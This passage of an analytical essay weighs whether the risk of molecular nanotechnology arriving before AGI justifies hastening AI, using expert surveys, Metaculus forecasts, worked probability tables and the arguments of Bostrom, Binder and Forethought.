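| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
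|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as the two most likely causes of extinction, with equal probability, but thought the weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people. They thought nanotechnology accidents, which would include accidental grey goo, were a tenth as likely as the weapons to cause extinction.

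Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. The medians leave out people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero. People also tend to give a higher total probability when a survey splits a danger into several named parts, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind.

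The survey did not ask when the technology would arrive, but nanotechnology weapons can kill a million people before 2100 only if they exist by then. Anyone who gave those deaths a 25% chance must have put the chance of arrival at 25% or more. Snodin's median date and feasibility range together imply a 10–35% chance that advanced nanotechnology exists by 2110. The typical participant therefore either thought it more likely to arrive than the middle of that range suggests, or thought that people would almost certainly use it to kill on a vast scale.

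The 5% also includes weapons that somebody builds after AGI or with its help, so the independent risk is only part of it.

Later forecasters have been much less worried. One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs before 2100, will be due to nanotechnology. The series defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In November 2025 the forecast from 183 people was 2%, compared with 28% for AI. On a companion question, forecasters gave a nanotechnology catastrophe a 48% chance of reducing the population by 95% or more.

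Together, the two forecasts imply that about one in a hundred global catastrophes would be a nanotechnology disaster that killed nearly everyone. If the chance of any global catastrophe before 2100 were one in three, the chance of such a disaster would be about 0.3%, roughly a fifteenth of the 2008 figure for extinction by nanotechnology weapons.

The Metaculus forecasters have little reason to be careful, because the question does not resolve until 2101, when they are unlikely to be alive to lose points for a wrong forecast. They also answered a different question from the conference participants, so the drop does not measure how far anyone's opinion has changed.

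## How much weight nanotechnology deserves in arguments for hastening AI

Even a small chance that APM arrives first could matter if the result might be human extinction. Suppose somebody could bring AGI forward by one year. As far as nanotechnology is concerned, this would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by at most:

one year's chance of independent APM × the chance that people use it catastrophically × the chance that AI would prevent this

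If APM has a 0.1% chance of arriving in a given year, people have an illustrative 10% chance of using it catastrophically once it arrives, and AI would be certain to stop them, then the chance that having AI that year prevents a catastrophe is 0.001 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 10,000.

This is an upper limit because a catastrophe would take time to happen after the first nanofactory is built. The 10% is the chance that people would eventually cause one if AGI never came. If AGI arrives two years after the first nanofactory, it may still be in time to prevent a catastrophe, so hastening AGI by a year gains less.

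### Which number matters most

| Input changed | New value | Benefit of one year's haste |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| Arrival rate | 0.0006% a year, as the sceptical commenter on Snodin's essay implied | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Arrival rate | 1% a year, if AI short of AGI makes research ten times as productive | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catastrophic use | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Catastrophic use | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
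| Prevention by AI | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Prevention by AI | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

The arrival rate matters most because it is by far the most uncertain. Its highest and lowest values here differ by a factor of about 1,700, compared with 50 for catastrophic use. The chance of prevention starts at 100%, so changing it can only lower the result. The 1% arrival rate also overstates the case for hastening AI, because it relies on help from AI, and hastening AI would bring that help sooner.

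Hastening AI to avert a 1 in 10,000 chance of nanotechnology catastrophe is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the risk from AI itself. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and one more year of safety research would reduce this to 9.9%. Skipping that year would add 1 in 1,000 to the risk from AI, ten times the nanotechnology risk it averted.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the background risk that builds up while humanity waits against the risk that comes all at once when somebody launches a superintelligence. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk.

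If nanotechnology were the only background risk, and safety research removed a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, Binder's rule would have humanity wait to launch AI until its risk fell to about 0.1%. A tenth of that is 1 in 10,000, which is about the yearly risk from nanotechnology. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. At the same rate of safety progress, launching at 3% would require a background risk of about 0.3% a year, roughly thirty times the risk from nanotechnology.

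### Counting AI's own nanotechnology as a reason for AI

In arguments for hastening AI, the relevant forecast is the chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives before transformative AI. The update of Snodin's estimate for short AI timelines put that chance at only 0.3–0.6%, compared with an 18–19% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040. Citing the larger figure as a reason to hurry would overstate the relevant chance by a factor of 30 to 60.

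Nearly all of the 18–19% involves nanotechnology that AI would help to create. Hastening AI would bring that danger nearer rather than avert it, so the danger is not a reason to hasten AI.

If somebody is going to build superintelligence eventually, nanofactories will probably follow whether it comes early or late. Hastening AI would therefore bring the danger from nanofactories closer without necessarily making it more likely. But it would leave less time to prepare, for example by designing factories that cannot run without outside supplies or by negotiating treaties.

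That lost time could cancel the whole benefit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and that superintelligence leads to it, and then a 1% chance of catastrophe even with the AI guarding against it. The combined risk is 0.5%. If another year of preparation would reduce that risk by a fiftieth, the reduction would be 1 in 10,000, the same as the benefit of hastening AI by a year. If preparation were slightly more useful than that, nanotechnology would become a reason to delay AI.

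Bostrom avoided this counting mistake in 2003 because his argument was about having a friendly superintelligence ready to protect us when nanofactories arrive. People make the mistake when they combine his conclusion with a forecast of nanotechnology from all sources.

The research organisation Forethought treats nanotechnology as a danger that AI could bring about, which weighs against hastening AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper lists APM among the destructive technologies that could follow, along with new bioweapons, insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. APM could be used to make the other weapons on the list, and new ones such as "mirrored" bacteria, against which the human immune system would have little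 defence.

APM might not be among the first of these technologies, because Forethought expects slower progress wherever research needs slow or expensive experiments. But it thinks AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human research into choosing the best experiments to run. It expects the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. Forethought does not claim this would be worse than progress at the usual pace, but it advises starting to prepare now.

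### Whether a superintelligence could manage the factories

The natural reply is that a well-aligned superintelligence could handle the nanofactories it had made possible. Bostrom returned to the argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and a blog summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 14* (2020), quotes his reasons. He argues that a superintelligence would be less likely than people to make mistakes, more likely to notice when a new technology called for precautions, and better at taking them. Superintelligence would therefore reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way around.

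That asymmetry is a good reason to prefer AI first, other things being equal. But this depends on the superintelligence being both aligned and available in time. Many human-level AIs could greatly speed up nanotechnology research without being able to police the results. If Legg is right that three to six years separate minimal from full AGI, the first nanofactories could appear during those years. Forethought likewise warns that some of the challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does.

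The reply also assumes that whoever controls the superintelligence wants to protect everybody. An AI can obey a government or company that wants to rule the world, and nanofactories would help that government or company do so. Alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would then make a permanent dictatorship more likely.

If two rival governments each had an obedient superintelligence, they might still fear each other's factories. Forethought gives the example of a country that expects its rival to develop an effective missile defence and feels pressure to attack before its own missiles become useless. Better advice from their AIs would help both governments but would not necessarily give them the same interests.

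People would also have to act on the advice quickly. Forethought imagines the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster while people still think and act at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A superintelligence could draft an agreement on nanofactories in minutes, but governments might need months to accept it unless they had handed over the decision beforehand.

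The assumption that AGI would certainly prevent a nanotechnology catastrophe is therefore very favourable to the case for haste, and haste could make it less realistic. According to the summary of chapter 14, Bostrom worries that projects racing one another would invest less in safety. If racing brings AGI a year sooner, the AGI is less likely to be the friendly protector that the argument requires.

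### Nanotechnology could also hasten AI

Nanotechnology could also hasten AI. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom divided the existential risks from nanotechnology into three groups: better computing hardware, which could bring strong AI sooner; weapons, with the arms races they might start; and grey goo. He found arms races and grey goo the most troubling, and thought that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk. 80,000 Hours also lists more powerful computers among the dangers of APM.

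*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains why cheaper computers might be harmful. With more computing power, developers can build AI by brute force and with less understanding of how it works. An AI with a lot of spare hardware may also improve faster, leaving people less time to respond. And small projects, which may be less careful, have a better chance of building AI first. Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was probably undesirable, at least for someone who cares about future generations as much as about people alive today.

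Cheap computers would have two opposing effects on the ordering argument. If they doubled AGI's arrival rate from 5% to 10% a year, the average wait for AGI after the first nanofactory would fall from 20 years to 10, and people would have less time to misuse the factories without AGI to guard against it.

But the AI might be more dangerous. Suppose superintelligence normally has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 25% chance if people rush to build it on computers made by nanofactories. Each year of haste now would then avoid a further 0.1% × 5%, or 1 in 20,000, chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, the link strengthens the case for building AI first by about half, though the total reduction in risk is still only 1.5 in 10,000.

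Bostrom's objections to abundant hardware apply wherever the hardware comes from, so they also count against hastening AI by buying more computers.

### Long halts are different

Nanotechnology deserves more weight when the proposal is to stop AI for decades. The chance of APM being developed without AGI is tiny in any one year, but it adds up, and a 30-year halt would also give laboratories time to reach many of the remaining milestones.

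The table compares a steady arrival rate of 0.1% a year with one that rises evenly to 0.5% over 30 years and then stays there. The 0.5% figure is roughly the long-run rate that Snodin's median date implies, after allowing for a 50% chance that the technology is impossible. Both versions keep the illustrative 10% chance of catastrophic use.

| Length of halt | APM arrives, steady rate | APM arrives, rising rate | Chance of catastrophe |
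|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 1% | 1.7% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 30 years | 3% | 9% | 0.3–0.9% |
| 50 years | 5% | 17% | 0.5–1.7% |

A six-month pause to test a new AI system adds almost no risk of a nanotechnology catastrophe, but a 30-year halt adds a risk of between 1 in 340 and 1 in 120, comparable to dangers that governments take seriously.

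The rising rate could still be too low, because a ban on building more advanced AI might not remove existing AI. Chemists could keep using it to design proteins and molecular tools. If that kept the arrival rate at 1% a year, APM would have a 26% chance of arriving within 30 years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 2.6%. A stricter ban that also removed the computers used for scientific AI would slow APM down.

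With a permanent ban on advanced AI, the arrival rate of nanotechnology would eventually stop mattering, because the technology would probably get built if it is feasible. On Snodin's 20–70% range for feasibility, the chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe would then approach 2–7%. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

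Even then, the risk from nanotechnology would seldom be reason enough to hasten AI. A 30-year halt that cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10% would add less than one percentage point of risk from nanotechnology under either rate in the table. Nanotechnology could change the conclusion only for someone who thought AI was already fairly safe, or that 30 more years would hardly make it safer.

*Superintelligence 27* includes a more speculative reason to worry about long waits, an argument from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilisation that has spread between them, so at least one step from a bare star to such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, because one that spread through space would be visible too. In that case, the dangers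 that come before AI may be worse than they look.

This is a reason to take unknown dangers, which might include nanotechnology, more seriously. But the hard step could equally be behind us, for example at the origin of life. A commenter on the notes adds that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. None of this gives much reason to raise the estimate for APM in particular.

### What people now cite as reasons for haste

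Bostrom changed his position well before AGI seemed close. He recommended haste in 2003, but by 2014, according to the reading-group notes, he judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI. He still wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but no longer considered this a sufficient reason to hurry.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is much more favorable to developing AI quickly. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But nanotechnology has almost disappeared from Bostrom's argument. He names war, bioweapons, political breakdown, and swarms of autonomous drones as dangers. The closest he comes to molecular machines is a reference to Freitas's book *Nanomedicine* in a passage about curing disease.

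The omission may partly reflect the paper's scope, since Bostrom considers what would be best for people alive today. In an introduction to the forum version, he says he had originally planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk as well, but set that aside to keep the text from growing longer. Nanotechnology might have featured more in that analysis.

Including nanotechnology would have made almost no difference to the half he wrote. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, or about 1,400 if it cures ageing. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore increases life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. A life expectancy of 40 more years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 250 times the 0.01% that nanotechnology adds at the starting values. Including that risk would raise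 the 97% limit by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

In another version of the model, AI becomes safer while people wait. If AI initially has a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best waiting time of about 9.4 years. Adding the risk from nanotechnology shortens that by 12 days.

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, while researchers study the finished system. For many of the settings he tries, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Going by the figures above, nanotechnology is not a reason to avoid a pause of that length.

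The two most relevant works of 2025 and 2026 do not use nanotechnology as the 2003 paper did. Forethought treats it as something AI may bring, and Bostrom argues for speed without mentioning it. Anyone who still cites nanotechnology as a leading reason to hasten AI has to argue for an arrival rate far above 0.1% a year and explain why AI would not raise that rate further.

### The case for watching

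A worried government could also get the two technologies in the preferred order by slowing or redirecting APM. This would be much easier than bringing AGI forward safely, because so few organisations work on APM. Bostrom recommends this kind of choice in his book under the name "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and advancing the ones that protect against them.

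There is no strong case for holding APM back yet. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether developing it would be good or bad overall, since it might also improve medicine and make people less vulnerable to pandemics. But somebody should be tracking its development. Snodin estimated that the equivalent of about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, and 80,000 Hours thinks there should be at least two or three.

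The work would cost very little and would address the most uncertain number in the calculation. If a laboratory made a working moving part by mechanosynthesis, and the estimated chance of nanotechnology arriving without AI's help rose to about 1% a year, a year of haste would be worth about 1 in 1,000. Observers could also study safeguards for nanofactories, which people will need whether humans or AI design them.

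80,000 Hours raises two doubts about doing much work on APM now. It thinks warning signs are very likely, so people may be able to wait for them. It also suspects that present work could be irrelevant if automated research develops the technology. The second doubt applies more to detailed policies than to monitoring, since someone would still need to notice when AI began making rapid progress on APM.

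The first doubt depends on whether observers can recognise the signs. 80,000 Hours gives the example of commercial research groups forming around the subject, which has already happened, since CBN's predecessor was at work by 2008. The company's existence alone is weak evidence of when a factory might arrive, so observers would need to follow its experiments and any attempts by other laboratories to repeat them.

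They would also have to be careful about publicity. 80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to APM could attract people who want to build it, and that poor early work could put others off studying the risks. A few specialists who read the patents and papers and talk to the laboratories would avoid most of that danger.
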